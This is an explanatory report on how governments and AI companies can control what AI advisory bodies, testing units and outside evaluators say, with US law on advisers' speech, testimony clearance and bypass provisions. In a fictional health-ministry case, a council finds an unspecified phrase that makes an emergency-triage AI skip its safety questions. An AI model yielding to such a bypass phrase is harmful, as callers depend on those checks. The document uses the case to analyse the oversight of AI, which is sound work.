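# Independence of AI Advisory and Oversight Bodies from Executive Control of Their Statements

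## What does it mean for an executive to control what an AI advisory body says?

Governments and AI companies appoint outside experts to advise them on artificial intelligence, and they let outside organisations test AI models for faults and dangerous abilities. What these advisers and testers say in reports, interviews or answers to legislators may be unwelcome to whoever appointed them. The executive, meaning a government's political leadership or a company's management, controls what a body says to the extent that it can prevent or alter a statement, or punish the people who make it.

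An executive can control what an advisory body says even if the body is independent in other ways. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which created the European Union's scientific panel on AI, bars from membership anyone whose job or contract with an AI provider could compromise their judgement. That rule protects the panel from industry, but it does not determine whether the Commission can hold back what the panel writes.

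### The bodies and who appoints them

An advisory body gives advice that its appointing authority may reject. The appointing authority is the official, agency or company that chooses the body's members and usually pays its costs. An oversight body instead checks an AI developer or an agency and reports what it finds.

Government advisory committees are the most familiar type. In the United States, they are governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, and most of their members are volunteers, as Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) explains. There are over 1,000 such committees. According to The Fulcrum, they must open their meetings to the public, and each lapses after two years unless the government renews it. One of them, the president's technology council, can have up to 24 members, and Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory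 council* lists the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta among them. British departments have scientific advisory committees, whose task is to help officials obtain and interpret scientific information, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021).

A government testing unit runs its own experiments on AI models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standards agency of the U.S. Department of Commerce. Its testers therefore ultimately report to a cabinet secretary, which makes them easier to direct than a committee of professors with jobs elsewhere.

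International scientific panels usually spread the power of appointment more widely. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts for the UN's panel on AI and the General Assembly appoints them. For the EU panel, the Commission both draws up the list and makes the appointments. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence, after a 2023 summit in Britain. Its advisory panel is made up of government nominees, but the independent experts have full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

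Companies also appoint advisory bodies. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI asked its new council to advise it and pose questions, but said it remained "responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI reportedly continued with a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT despite the council's unanimous warning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A company can reject an advisory body's advice, so this doesn't show whether the council was free to speak.

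A few company bodies can do more than advise. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up, but its broader recommendations do not bind Meta. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of these recommendations in whole or part, by the Board's own count. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors, and its appointees now hold a majority on the company's board.

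Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test a developer's models, often before release. The developer does not choose their staff, but it decides whether to give them access and on what terms. Practice varies, and one evaluator, SecureBio, has published reports on unreleased models independently of the developers.

### Three kinds of statement

An advisory body's collective report carries the body's name and some of the authority of whoever appointed it. It is also the statement the executive can influence most easily, because the text usually passes through a secretariat. Two parts of the European Commission provide the secretariat for the EU panel, which is also responsible for publishing the panel's opinions on a Commission website.

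A member of an advisory body may speak in an individual capacity, for example by writing a newspaper column about a model her committee has studied. The rules for this tend to cover what information she shares and whether she speaks in the body's name. The FSA Science Council, which advises Britain's food regulator, asks members to tell the chair when someone invites them to speak in public as council members. The UK government forbids members of one of its scientific committees from sharing confidential material from their role, "including when speaking in a personal capacity".

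The phrase "in their personal capacity" causes some confusion. Experts on the UN and EU panels also serve in that capacity, but there it means that they represent no government or employer while doing the panel's work. It does not establish whether they may criticise the appointing authority in the press.

Testimony is what a witness tells a legislature, normally in a written statement followed by questions. Officials of the US executive branch testify routinely, and the Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Testimony by Executive Branch Officials* traces the practice to Congress's first investigation of the executive, into a failed military campaign of 1791. Two things set testimony apart. The audience has power over the executive, since it can change the law or withhold money. And half of it happens live: an office can approve the written statement days ahead, but nobody can edit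 the answer to a question that a senator has only just asked. (Officials can still agree with a witness beforehand on what to avoid.)

The same professor might do all three in one week, under different rules each time, so a report being free from executive control does not mean its authors are.

### The means of control

From the most direct to the least, an appointing authority can use the following.

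1. Prior clearance. The body or member needs the authority's approval before publishing or speaking. An unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal, so the authority need not give a reason.
2. Editing. Officials or managers rewrite passages, and the text goes out under the experts' names.
3. Delay. The authority lets the statement out, but after the decision that it was about.
4. Non-publication. The body finishes its work and the authority keeps it, as CAISI's superiors reportedly did in June 2026 when they told it to pause public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
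5. Redaction. The authority removes particular words or figures and publishes the rest.
6. Confidentiality duties. A law or contract forbids members to disclose specified information. How much this restricts them depends on how broadly the text defines what is confidential.
7. Non-disparagement clauses. A contract forbids criticism of the other party, whether or not the criticism reveals a secret.
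8. The threat of dismissal, dissolution or lost funding. Here nobody touches the text at all.

The eighth works through what members expect to happen, which makes it hard to prove. According to a count by the journal *Nature*, cited by Michigan Public, the second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused federal committees, including one that had never met. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", which doesn't show that anyone closed them over their statements. But members of the remaining committees know that theirs could be closed too. Financial dependence puts similar pressure on evaluators. Tech Policy Press points out that many are small enough to depend financially on the companies whose products they assess.

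How direct a measure is does not reliably indicate how much harm it does, partly because the public notices some measures and not others. Readers can see the black bar where text was redacted, but outsiders cannot tell an unpublished report from one that no one wrote.

### What the executive wants and what the public wants

Executives want control mainly to keep secrets and to have the organisation take one position. The American government openly gives the second reason. The White House budget office, OMB (2025), calls consistency between the president's budget and what agencies tell Congress and the media "essential", and requires agencies to clear such material with it before release. In 2017 OMB said its wider clearance process was meant to keep agencies' proposals and testimony in line with the president's "policies and programs".

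There is a democratic argument for executive control, which is that voters elect the president but not the advisers. British ministers must answer to Parliament for the performance of the committees their departments sponsor, so they will naturally want some say in what those committees do. A company's managers have a weaker version of this argument because they answer to shareholders and courts, and a council's careless remark can end up in a lawsuit.

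The public wants advice it can trust, which usually means the advisers could have reached a different conclusion. Juan Meza, a mathematician who has sat on several US committees, told Michigan Public about one that advised the Department of Energy against an investment in supercomputers. He said the committee's independence allowed it to say no, and the department's leaders reluctantly agreed. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who served on NASA's astrophysics committee until the agency ended it, recalled that officials ignored some advice that members still thought was important to put on record.

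Control also has a drawback for the executive. If a ministry can block bad news, a reassuring report from its own council is weak evidence, even when the ministry has nothing to hide, because readers know they would never have seen an alarming one.

### Why a security review is different

An executive can keep secrets without any power over an advisory body's conclusions, by using a security review that can only remove classified, proprietary or dangerous details. AI testing produces many such details. UK AISI, the British government's testing unit, considers how much evaluators should share an open question, because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

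The Pentagon's procedure for testimony separates the security check from the policy check, so a statement can pass one and fail the other. In an older version of the Department of Defense's *Testimony Clearance Flow Chart*, a security office first checks whether the witness's statement would reveal secrets and certifies it. The department's lawyers then send the statement to OMB, which checks whether it fits the president's programme and either clears it or returns comments.

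In principle, one can tell a security review from prior clearance by asking the reviewer for a reason. A security reviewer should be able to identify the secret, and would remove it whether the report was flattering or damning. Under prior clearance, the reviewer can block a statement simply because they disagree with it.

A company's right to review a report for confidential information can also let it block conclusions that depend on that information. In June 2026 the evaluator METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. Both sides informally understood that the review concerned confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But METR told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public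 information, and that they should not regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define confidential information to include whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using an unreleased model. A rule that protects only confidential information can therefore let the company suppress the evaluator's own findings. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and there is no sign that it abused this power in METR's case, but the wording would allow much more. Vague categories have a similar effect in public law. The EU regulation lets the secretariat withhold an opinion to protect the "strategic interests of the Union", which could cover much more than trade secrets.

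METR obtained narrower terms for a pilot study of four AI companies earlier in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could redact non-public facts about themselves but had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week in advance as notice. They could also leave the study without any public mention of it until they approved the use of their information.

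### A warning on its way to publication

In a fictional case, a health ministry wants to use a commercial AI model to rank emergency calls by urgency, and it asks its council of eight outside experts whether the model is fit for the job. The council runs 400 of the ministry's recorded calls through the model. The model rates 31 of them less urgent than the nurses did, and nine of those 31 callers were having heart attacks. The council also finds a phrase that makes the model skip its safety questions. On 1 March all eight members sign a draft whose main sentence is "The ministry should not put this model into service." The ministry plans to launch the model on 15 April.

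The draft goes first to the council's secretariat, two employees of the ministry. One of them changes "should not put this model into service" to "should consider further testing" and moves the 31 calls to an annex. This form of control is *editing*. The members can reverse the changes if the council has the last word on its own text. Otherwise, their eight signatures appear under a text that no longer contains the warning.

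A security reviewer reads the report next. She strikes out the phrase that defeats the safety questions, since any prankster could use it, and some accuracy scores that the developer supplied in confidence. Readers would still learn that the model misjudged 31 calls in 400 and that the council advises against it. Suppose she also strikes out the number of misjudged calls, on the ground that the recordings are confidential. The report would then give the council's advice without the evidence for it. This is *redaction* used as a means of control, and an outsider may be unable to tell it from the legitimate cuts.

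On 20 March the text goes to the minister's office for *prior clearance*. The office can refuse, offer approval in return for a milder conclusion, or not reply. If it doesn't reply, 15 April passes, the model goes into service, and on 2 June the office approves the report unchanged. This is *delay*, which the council would find hard to call censorship because the text is intact. *Non-publication* takes even less effort if the council has no website of its own, because the ministry can file the report without publishing it.

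One member, a cardiologist, decides to speak for herself. Her *confidentiality duty* covers the test results, so she can tell a reporter that she has doubts about the model but cannot mention the nine heart attacks. A *non-disparagement clause* in her contract would stop her from voicing her doubts too.

A parliamentary committee invites the council's chair to testify. The ministry cuts the recommendation from his written statement before clearing it. At the hearing, a legislator asks him whether the council advised against the launch, and he must answer immediately. All eight members' terms end in September, and the minister will choose whom to reappoint.

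## When may a US federal adviser speak or testify without permission?

An outside expert on a US federal committee can usually speak in public without permission, but the president or agency that appointed her can usually remove her for doing so. Several rules produce this result. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates the committee's work, and ethics rules limit the fees that members accept and how they use their titles. A White House circular requires agencies to clear their testimony, and the First Amendment restricts how the government may punish people for speaking.

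### What the Advisory Committee Act requires

The Act covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, unless all its members are full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), requires the president or an agency head to authorise the committee first. The committee may not meet until a charter is on file stating its purpose, its cost, the official it reports to and how often it expects to meet.

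An advisory committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and there must be provisions to keep its advice from being "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The second requirement is the Act's most direct limit on executive control, but it is weaker than its wording suggests. Congress wrote it as a guideline for its own committees when they draft laws creating advisory bodies, and told the president and agency heads to follow it to the extent it applies. The Act does not define "inappropriately".

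Federal appeals courts disagree about whether judges can enforce these guidelines. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit decided that the balance requirement gave it no usable standard for judging the membership of trade committees. In 2020 the First Circuit let the Union of Concerned Scientists challenge a directive that kept Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant holders off the agency's committees.

The rules on openness are firmer. The government must announce each meeting in advance, and anyone may attend or file a statement. An agency can close part of a meeting only on grounds listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, such as classified information or trade secrets, and must give its reasons in writing. *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a critique from the Act's first years, describes how, before 1976, OMB let an agency head close a meeting to protect the "free exchange of internal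 views", a ground the Sunshine Act does not list.

A committee must also keep minutes and let the public inspect its reports, working papers and drafts, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In 1988 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the exemption for internal government memoranda does not generally cover what an advisory committee writes. If an official softens a committee's draft, journalists may therefore be able to compare the two versions.

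That helps only if officials comply. *Toward an Open Advisory System* pointed out that the law did not punish officials who abused the exemptions, and that information won in court often arrived too late to matter. A current case has the same timing problem. On 30 September 2026 the Defense Secretary commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future warfare that includes Elon Musk, with findings due by 28 January 2027. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, alleging in POGO's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that the panel had already met at least twice without complying with the Act. Three weeks later a judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).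 She has not yet ruled whether the Pentagon broke the law, and the panel may finish before she does.

The Act also gives the executive some control over committees that comply with it. A federal official must chair or attend every meeting and can adjourn it. The official must also approve each meeting in advance and, unless the committee advises the president, approve the agenda. An agency can therefore keep a subject off the agenda if it does not want advice on it.

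These rules apply to the committee as a body. The Act does not require an individual member to get permission before publishing a newspaper column, nor does it protect her if the agency objects to it.

### Where the Act stops

Subcommittees are the widest gap in the Federal Advisory Committee Act's coverage. The Act defines an advisory committee to include "any subcommittee or other subgroup", but the General Services Administration, which manages the system, has long exempted subcommittees that report only to their parent committee. In 1983 the courts accepted a similar argument about President Reagan's commission on government waste. The commission's task forces did most of the research in private, and the judges held that the Act did not cover them because they advised the commission and not the president.

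The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) could work the same way. The order that created it (Federal Register, 2025) lets it set up subgroups that give "preliminary information directly to the PCAST". The full council would still have to meet in public to adopt a report, but the public would learn little if that meeting were short and only approved a finished text.

A committee made up only of officials falls outside the Act. This may matter for the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI that President Trump announced in October 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists four leaders, all officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. But Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that outsiders also take part, including the venture capitalist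 David Sacks and the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Under a 2005 appeals court ruling on Vice President Cheney's energy task force, outsiders can attend and argue without bringing a group under the Act, so long as none has a vote or, where the group decides by consensus, a veto.

The Act exempts committees used by the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, and the director of national intelligence can exempt his own office's committees on security grounds. The Act's general rules also exclude committees of the National Academy of Sciences, which now follow separate, lighter requirements. These committees made up nearly half of the government's scientific advisory system in the early 1970s, according to *Toward an Open Advisory System*.

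Even a committee that the Act fully covers can only advise. When a presidential committee publishes recommendations, the president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about them or why he will do nothing. He can also let the committee lapse at the end of its two years. The PCAST order gives members no fixed terms and does not require the president to have a reason for removing one.

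### Special government employees and representatives

An agency can appoint an outside expert to a committee as a *special government employee* or as a *representative*. The government expects special government employees to work no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay, and normally chooses them for their own judgement. They count as federal employees for most ethics purposes. Representatives speak for an outside interest, such as a trade union or an industry. The government expects them to be partial, so it does not treat them as employees or apply the employee ethics rules to them.

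In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that some agencies had blurred the distinction by appointing experts as representatives when they wanted the experts' own independent advice. As representatives, these members did not have to make the financial disclosures required of special government employees.

For special government employees, the main ethics rule on speech limits payment. The eCFR's *Teaching, speaking, and writing* (as of July 2026) bars all federal employees from accepting outside money for a talk or article that relates to their official duties. A full-time employee may not be paid for one that deals in significant part with the agency's programmes. A special government employee may be paid to discuss those programmes in general, and during her appointment she must refuse money only for discussing matters assigned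 to her. If she serves 60 days a year or fewer, the ban covers only matters involving specific parties, such as a company's contract or a lawsuit, in which she has participated personally and substantially.

In one of the regulation's examples, a lawyer serves on a committee that reviews procurement rules. He may sell an article criticizing those rules during the review, but not an account of a closed session in which a small business disclosed proprietary information.

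Some limits on fees apply to an adviser no matter how few days she serves. She cannot take a fee if she was invited mainly because of her government position, or if the invitation came from someone whose interests her duties could substantially affect. Neither limit applies if she takes no fee. She may mention her committee seat as one of several biographical details, but she may not use it to promote a talk. In a scientific journal, she may give the title more prominence if she adds a disclaimer that the agency finds satisfactory.

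The regulation also notes that some agencies require advance review of speeches and articles, to check for a disclaimer and for nonpublic information. This review can grow into control over opinions. In *Freedom of Speech in Government Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), David Resnik accepted review of government scientists' media contacts if its only purpose was to let the administration prepare its response. He was writing about full-time employees, whom the public might mistake for official spokesmen. Fewer people would make that mistake about a part-time adviser with a university post, so the case for reviewing the adviser's statements is weaker.

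### Circular A-19 and the people it misses

Testimony has its own clearance rule, Circular A-19 (OMB, 1979), and OMB still listed the 1979 revision in 2026. Before an agency sends Congress a draft bill or written official views on a pending one, it must submit the text to OMB. OMB consults other agencies before it returns its advice, and the agency should allow at least five working days.

The circular formally leaves agencies some independence. When OMB disagrees with an agency's report on a bill, the agency must reconsider but may keep its view if it includes OMB's objection. A witness who gives uncleared views orally should tell the committee what advice, if any, OMB has given. The Trump administration's guidance is stricter in tone. Vought (2025) wrote in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* that OMB resolves all issues before it clears a text, which includes making testimony fit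 administration policy. The process also covers talking points and agencies' written answers after a hearing.

The circular does not apply to the legislative and judicial branches, to agencies with a bypass provision (a statutory clause that lets them report to Congress without clearance), or to people who are not expressing an agency's official views. Vought describes the testimony it covers as given "on behalf of the Administration". A professor who testifies for herself is not speaking for the Administration, even if she sits on federal committees.

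The committee's own report is more exposed to a clearance requirement. The circular defines "agency" to include any commission, board "or other establishment of the Government", and it covers recommendations on legislation in reports that an agency makes public. OMB could argue that an advisory committee is such an establishment and therefore needs clearance for a report urging Congress to pass a bill. The better reading may be that a body with no power to act has no official position for OMB to coordinate, but the text is unclear.

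The circular is an instruction from the president's office to agencies. Breaking it is not a crime, and Congress can hear from whomever it likes. A witness who testifies without permission risks losing her post, but the Constitution gives her some protection against that.

### What the First Amendment cases settle

The basic rule comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for a letter to a newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him. When a public employee speaks as a citizen on a matter of public concern, courts must weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently.

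In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court held five to four that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties, because they are not then speaking as citizens. Courts therefore do not apply the balancing test to such speech. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, had alleged that his superiors retaliated against him for a memo telling them that a search warrant rested on a misleading statement. Under this rule, an adviser may have less protection for what she writes in her committee's report than for what she tells a newspaper about the same subject, because writing the report is her job.

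*Lane v. Franks* (2014) is the closest case on whether testifying is part of an adviser's job. Edward Lane ran a youth programme at a public college in Alabama and testified under subpoena about a state legislator who had collected a salary there without working. The college later dismissed him. The Supreme Court held unanimously that truthful sworn testimony outside an employee's ordinary duties is speech as a citizen, even if he learned the facts at work. That reasoning should cover most federal advisers, since their duty is to advise an agency, not Congress. But the case concerned testimony in a criminal trial, and the Court did not consider a witness who testifies at a hearing by invitation rather than subpoena.

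The government must meet a harder test to restrict employees' speech in advance than to dismiss them for it afterward. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (*NTEU*, 1995), the Supreme Court considered a law that banned federal employees from accepting fees for any speech or article, even one unrelated to their jobs. Those affected included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. The government had to show that the need for such a broad ban outweighed the interests of all these employees and their audiences, and it failed.

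*Sanjour v. EPA* (1995), from the federal appeals court in Washington, applied the same test to travel expenses. Two EPA employees who often criticised the agency wanted to speak to an environmental group in North Carolina. Ethics rules barred them from accepting travel expenses for unofficial talks about their work, but employees whose talks the EPA had approved could accept them. The court struck the rules down, partly because they let the agency favour speech it liked. The government then rewrote its ethics regulation (Federal Register, 2000), and the current text lets most employees accept travel expenses for talks on their official work even where they must refuse a fee.

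Courts have been much more willing to enforce secrecy agreements. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer, had promised to submit his writings to the agency before publication, but he published a book on the fall of Saigon without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced the agreement and gave the government his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A cleared adviser who has signed a similar promise must therefore submit her manuscript even if she is sure it contains no secrets.

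These cases leave open how far the protection extends to an unpaid adviser whom the president can dismiss at will. In 1996 the Court applied the *Pickering* balance to independent contractors, which suggests that a salary is not essential. But the Court has long let elected officials replace people in policymaking and confidential posts for political reasons, and a president would argue that he must be free to choose whose advice he takes. I doubt a court would order a president to keep consulting someone he distrusts, although it might treat an agency's removal of a technical expert differently.

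### Congress can ask, and can compel

Federal employees also have a right to petition Congress or give it information, and this right does not depend on balancing. Under section 7211 of title 5, which dates from 1912, it "may not be interfered with or denied". Congress passed the section after Presidents Roosevelt and Taft had forbidden civil servants to lobby for better pay except through their department heads. The section provides no penalty, and courts have generally refused to let employees sue under it directly. It protects only employees, which should include a special government employee who holds an appointment and works under supervision. Representative members are not employees, but they need the right less because the agency has less power over them.

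A congressional committee can also subpoena an adviser, and refusing to comply can be a crime. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long said it will not prosecute an official who refuses because the president has claimed *executive privilege*, the power to keep some advice and deliberations confidential.

Officials and critics have long disputed how far that privilege covers outside advisers. In 1954 President Eisenhower directed the Defense Department to keep its employees from testifying about internal advice, and many agencies took this as grounds for refusing almost any request. Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon each later said that only the president could invoke the privilege. *Toward an Open Advisory System* accepted it for the president's personal consultations and full-time staff, but called its extension to reports by part-time advisers "unjustifiable".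 Courts have not drawn so clear a line. *Soucie v. David* (1971) limited the withholding of facts in such reports. In 1997 the appeals court in Washington held that the privilege can cover advice that senior White House aides request and receive on the president's behalf, but expressly left aside demands from Congress.

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on whether the Department of Government Efficiency, which the administration describes as purely advisory, must answer FOIA requests. The administration argues that even limited questioning intrudes on the "autonomy and confidentiality of presidential advisors" (CBS News, *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*). The Court will probably rule by summer 2027, and a broad ruling for the administration would strengthen later claims that presidential advisers should not have to explain their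 work to outsiders.

### A PCAST member receives an invitation

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force asked PCAST for a report on AI risk on 15 October 2026. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days for its own work, until mid-February 2027. Suppose that in January a Senate committee invites a PCAST member to testify on AI risk. She is an engineer who does not work for an AI company and has received a security clearance to work on the report.

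Unlike most members, she is independent of the industry. Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies. The National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists AMD's Lisa Su and Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the appointees. Members like these would also have to consider company secrets and shareholders.

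The adviser first needs to find out which kind of member she is. Her appointment papers should settle this. The founding order does not, because it refers to "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government". Suppose she is a special government employee who serves 20 days a year.

As a member of PCAST, she cannot speak for the council on her own authority. PCAST advises the president and answers requests from him and its two co-chairs. She can describe what happened in its public meetings and give the senators the minutes. If the White House sends her to support its position on a bill, she is testifying for the administration, and OMB will clear her text. If the senators ask for the unfinished draft of the AI report, she could argue that the Advisory Committee Act opens drafts to the public, and the White House could reply that this draft belongs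 to a subgroup the Act does not cover.

As a private expert, she can accept the invitation and send her statement straight to the committee, listing PCAST among her other posts and saying that the views are her own. Circular A-19 does not apply. She must leave out any trade secrets that AI developers gave the government, because it is a crime for federal employees, including special government employees, to disclose them without legal authority. She can probably accept a fee from a university to lecture on AI risk in general, if the university wants her for her expertise and has no large stake in PCAST's work. She could not take the same fee from an AI company whose models the report might affect.

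The president could remove an adviser the day after she testified without permission. She would argue that *Lane v. Franks* protects her because she spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, about a subject she had studied for years before her appointment. The government would answer that no subpoena compelled her to testify and that a president can stop asking someone for advice at any time. No Supreme Court case resolves this dispute.

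An adviser with a security clearance has signed a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life. In open session she cannot reveal or confirm anything classified, even if a newspaper has already printed it. If her access included the most sensitive intelligence, she probably also agreed to submit related writing for security review. That requirement would cover her written testimony, and a court could enforce it under *Snepp*. The committee can hold a closed session with cleared staff, but the executive branch maintains that the president decides who receives classified information, a claim many in Congress reject. She would be safer asking the agency that owns the information to authorise the disclosure first, unless she is using a legal whistleblower channel.

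If the White House tells the adviser not to appear and the committee subpoenas her, she risks contempt of Congress by refusing, although the Justice Department may not prosecute. If she testifies, she can give her own view of AI risk, since no privilege covers her technical opinions. Questions about what she told the president in private are harder. The privilege is his to claim, so she cannot waive it for him, and if he has claimed it, she must decide at the hearing whether to answer.

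## Can a law let a board report to Congress without executive approval?

Congress can order an agency to send it reports and testimony without White House approval, and has done so since the 1970s. Such a bypass provision overrides Circular A-19, but it does not protect the person who wrote the document from dismissal. Protecting that person became much harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the members of a regulatory commission for any reason.

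### How three bypass provisions differ

A 1974 law, section 250 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, bars officials from requiring certain financial regulators to submit testimony, legislative recommendations or comments on bills "for approval, comments, or review" before Congress receives them. These regulators include the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions. To qualify for this protection, a document must state that its views are the agency's own and "do not necessarily represent the views of the President".

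Section 250 bans only a requirement to get White House approval, so a chair can still choose to ask for it. The section also covers only what the agency tells Congress about legislation, not speeches, press releases or new regulations.

Section 1113(c) of title 49 applies the same ban to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, and extends it to budget requests. It also requires the board to send Congress a copy of any of these documents "at the same time" as it sends them to the president or OMB. OMB can still cut the board's budget request, but Congress will know what the board asked for. The president can also tell Congress that the board is wrong.

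The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who helps taxpayers in disputes with it, has the strictest statutory protection from executive review. Under section 7803(c) of title 26, the Advocate sends two reports a year directly to the tax committees of Congress "without any prior review or comment" from the IRS commissioner, the Treasury or the Office of Management and Budget. The ban applies even if the Advocate would welcome comments. It doesn't cover testimony, although Advocates have long noted in their written statements that nobody approved them in advance.

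None of the three clauses sets a penalty for an official who ignores it, and none limits dismissal. Safety board members have separate legal protection from dismissal, but the Advocate, whom the Treasury Secretary appoints, does not.

### The privacy board and its 2007 report

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, on the advice of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. Its job is to check how counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. The original law put the board inside the Executive Office of the President and let the president dismiss its five members at will.

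In spring 2007 the board prepared its first annual report to Congress. In May, *The Washington Post* reported that White House lawyers and other officials had made more than 200 changes to the draft. They cut a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials themselves had considered potentially intrusive. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in protest after most of his colleagues accepted the edits.

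The White House had not broken any law, because the board was one of its own offices and a president's staff routinely edit what his offices send out. The problem was that Congress would have read the report as the judgement of an outside check on the president.

Congress was already considering changes to the board, and in August 2007 it made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. The Senate now had to confirm all five members, who would serve staggered six-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The law required the board to report to Congress at least twice a year, publish as much as secrecy rules allowed and testify on request. The law relied on the board's separation from the White House and did not copy the tax law's ban on prior review. Congress also deleted the sentence saying that members served at the president's pleasure, but did not add a limit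 on dismissal.

The new board had no members until 2012, when the Senate confirmed the first four. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records lacked a sound legal basis and should end. The Justice Department had been defending the programme in court. White House lawyers probably would not have let the 2007 board publish that conclusion.

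### The 2025 removals

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, the White House personnel office emailed two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and he dismissed them. He also removed the third Democrat, leaving one Republican member, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members for a quorum.

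LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the dismissals were meant to deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate". The government argued that the president needed no reason to dismiss them. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them. He held that Congress had implied a limit on dismissal by creating an independent board, and he ordered the government to treat them as though they had never left.

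Six weeks later an appeals panel suspended his order. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a law must limit the president's removal power in very clear words, and this law doesn't mention removal. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases like a court. The privacy board decides no cases, and the panel described its function as analysing what the executive does and advising the president and Congress.

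The panel thus did not need to decide whether Congress could have protected the members if it had tried. The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the court heard argument on 17 November 2026. The members' lawyer relied on Congress's 2007 changes, which moved the board out of the Executive Office and deleted a crucial clause (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The Justice Department had called it implausible that the 2007 rewrite created a limit on dismissal (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

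The deletion supports the members' case, because Congress presumably had a reason for it. But the simplest way to protect members would have been to state that the president could not dismiss them at will, as Congress had done for other agencies many times before 2007. The government's reading is therefore probably stronger.

### The president's power to recommend

The Justice Department has objected for decades to laws that let agencies report to Congress without executive approval, even when no official has been fired. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to recommend to Congress "such Measures as he shall judge necessary and expedient". The Department argues that if an agency head urges Congress to pass a bill the president opposes, the executive branch is recommending a measure that the president has judged unnecessary. On this view, Congress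 may ask the executive branch for information, but it cannot forbid the president to read and correct what his subordinates send.

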